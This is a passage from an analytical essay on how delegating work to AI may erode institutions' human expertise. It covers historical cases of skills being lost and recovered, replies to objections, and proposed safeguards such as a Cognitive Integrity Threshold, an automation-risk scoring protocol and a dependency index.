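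But different assumptions can lead to a different result. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project and a more valuable long one. AI prevents learning by doing in their model too, yet it can lead the researcher to acquire more skill. Organisations do sometimes pull back, as Shell did from its forecasting system, and airlines keep their pilots flying by hand. However, pilots' mistakes are hard to hide, while a ministry whose officials no longer understand its own briefings may go years without a visible mistake to warn them.

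### Whether lost knowledge comes back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, present a model of ability and delegation in which dependence becomes irreversible past a threshold. They assume that people need some ability in order to learn and forget what they don't practise. Those assumptions already make such a threshold likely, so actual losses are a better guide than the model.

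Some organisations have recovered skills they had lost. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, out of concern that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Restoring the teaching was fairly easy because textbooks still described the method and other people still taught it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that stopped using software that had automated part of its accounting. The loss of skill became apparent only then, and the study describes how the staff recovered.

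The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, according to the Government Accountability Office (2009). Engineers eventually succeeded in making it again, but the problem cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the material had worked partly because of an impurity in an ingredient. The original makers had not known about the impurity, so even perfect records of what they understood would have omitted it.

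Recovery time depends on how many people are left to teach. If an office of 20 experienced analysts stops taking trainees and loses a tenth of its analysts each year, about four remain after 15 years. If each analyst can then train one newcomer every five years, and people keep leaving at the same rate, the office needs about another 17 years to get back to 20. After a pause of only five years, recovery would take about six years. A team of three with the same turnover has an even chance of having nobody left after 15 years. The danger of permanent loss is therefore greatest in small specialist teams, where few outsiders would notice the decline. AI tutors might shorten the training considerably, if somebody can still tell whether they teach the right things.

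In all three cases, someone with authority wanted the knowledge back and could pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect recovery to fail because anyone who tried would lose out to competitors, and they say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. No past case tests that prediction. The evidence supports the view that recovery is slow and expensive for a single organisation, but not that the loss would be irreversible for a society.

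### Objections and replies

Most people already depend on expertise they lack, as the head of an aircraft company depends on her engineers. Defenders of the long-term argument can reply that the engineers do understand the wing, and that human experts have different employers and loyalties. If a regulator, the company it regulates and the reporters who cover both all consult the same model, they can all miss the same mistake. The reply is sound, but it supports keeping some independent people in each field who still know the work, rather than a general halt to delegation. Most of the staff can rely on those people, as they always have.

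AI could also explain institutions to far more people than have ever understood them. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a response to Hartzog and Silbey, whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He asks what they are comparing AI with. In his view they describe institutions as they ought to work, and overlook failings that AI might reduce. In a review of the exchange for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz quotes Perlman's point that imperfect help from AI may be replacing no help at all, rather than a competent lawyer. (Perlman disclosed that he had thought of nearly all the points himself and that Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text", much the same division of work as at Fort Polk.)

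In response to this sort of hope, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who have read an explanation may still be unable to reconstruct the reasoning when the system fails. That is a serious problem for an official who has to sign a decision, but it matters less to a resident who only wants to know why the council chose her street. AI may well improve outsiders' understanding while reducing insiders'. This could improve oversight if outsiders can hold insiders to account, though outsiders who learn about the council only from AI are exposed to agenda control.

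Another objection is that human deliberation is slow and often biased. Delay harms people who are waiting for a permit or a benefit, and a senior person can shut down a discussion, as the agrochemical executive did with modified food. Sahoo replies that deliberation is a "public good that atrophies through disuse", so the law should reserve some major decisions for people and accept the inefficiency. Sahoo does not claim that people decide better than machines. The argument can justify a slow debate about a new power station, but it can't justify making thousands of claimants wait so that officials stay in practice, because officials could practise on old cases instead.

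According to Horwitz, the deeper difference is that Perlman weighs costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the possible loss so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Hartzog and Silbey's position therefore depends heavily on how hard recovery would be, and the known cases of recovery only partly support it. Horwitz adds in Jotwell that people's commitment to institutions was declining well before AI, and that AI is speeding up the decline. If he is right, restricting AI would slow the damage but not repair it.

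The most difficult objection to the long-term argument is that trustworthy AI could do the overseeing on people's behalf. An AI inspector would have read every page of the Nimrod safety case attentively. Lin and colleagues answer that more accurate AI gives people fewer chances to practise, so they are less ready for the rare failure. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI that does what its designers intend is not enough, because companies and states may give it aims that suit them better than the public. Neither answer shows that people would be worse off under an inspector that served them and hardly ever failed. They would still need to check whether they had such an inspector, and to notice if its owner later changed its instructions. A few hundred people who could test it independently might be enough. If so, most officials could lose their detailed understanding without much harm, as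 long as those few kept theirs and had the power to act.

### Three proposed limits

Lin and colleagues propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that a person needs to oversee AI that performs it. The person must be able, without help, to find faults in the output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call someone else. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another, so an average score would be misleading. A test could ask a doctor to review a chart with planted errors, or a programmer to find a planted bug. If the people in a role cannot reach the threshold, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the role, or hold someone else responsible for the result.

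That last rule is valuable because it stops an institution from blaming an official who never had a real chance to understand. But the proposal doesn't set a level for any job, and Lin and colleagues report no trial. They also expect staff under time pressure to answer the checks with stock phrases, which would make the checks another formality. The comprehension audits proposed for AI laboratories are a similar idea with a more detailed procedure, but they are also untried.

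Researchers at a laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander start earlier, before a company automates a role. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, first require a net benefit of at least 15%. They then score four risks from 0 to 1: loss of tacit knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation, and so does a weighted average of 0.60 or more. The score for tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot fully write down, is

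0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality.

A role that takes five years' experience and considerable expert judgement, and in which errors are serious, scores 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56. That is low enough for the role to be automated, so the test is less protective than it may sound. In the examples given, a company may automate invoice entry but keeps people in charge of senior architecture reviews, which score 0.80.

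The protocol is also meant to detect the build-up of many small decisions. It gives a warning when automated steps make up at least 80% of the working time in a process. However, a legal requirement for human oversight at any one step cancels the warning, even though the person at that step could be an official with formal authority but too little knowledge to use it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by agreement among the laboratory's experts, and they acknowledge that a company could adjust them to get the answer it wants. They have applied the protocol only to simplified example roles. A comparison with past automation decisions was under way in July 2026 but had no results.

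Šucha wants institutions to test regularly what their staff can still do without AI, and to track

dependency index = performance with AI − performance without AI.

He says almost no institution records this number, but it can be calculated for the colonoscopy study. After the Polish centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and in 22.4% when they did not. The index is therefore 2.9 points, which understates the six-point fall in their unaided detection rate. The index can also rise when nobody has lost any skill, because the AI has improved. An institution would learn more by tracking the unaided score over the years. It should also take some of the test questions from decisions its officials have recently signed.
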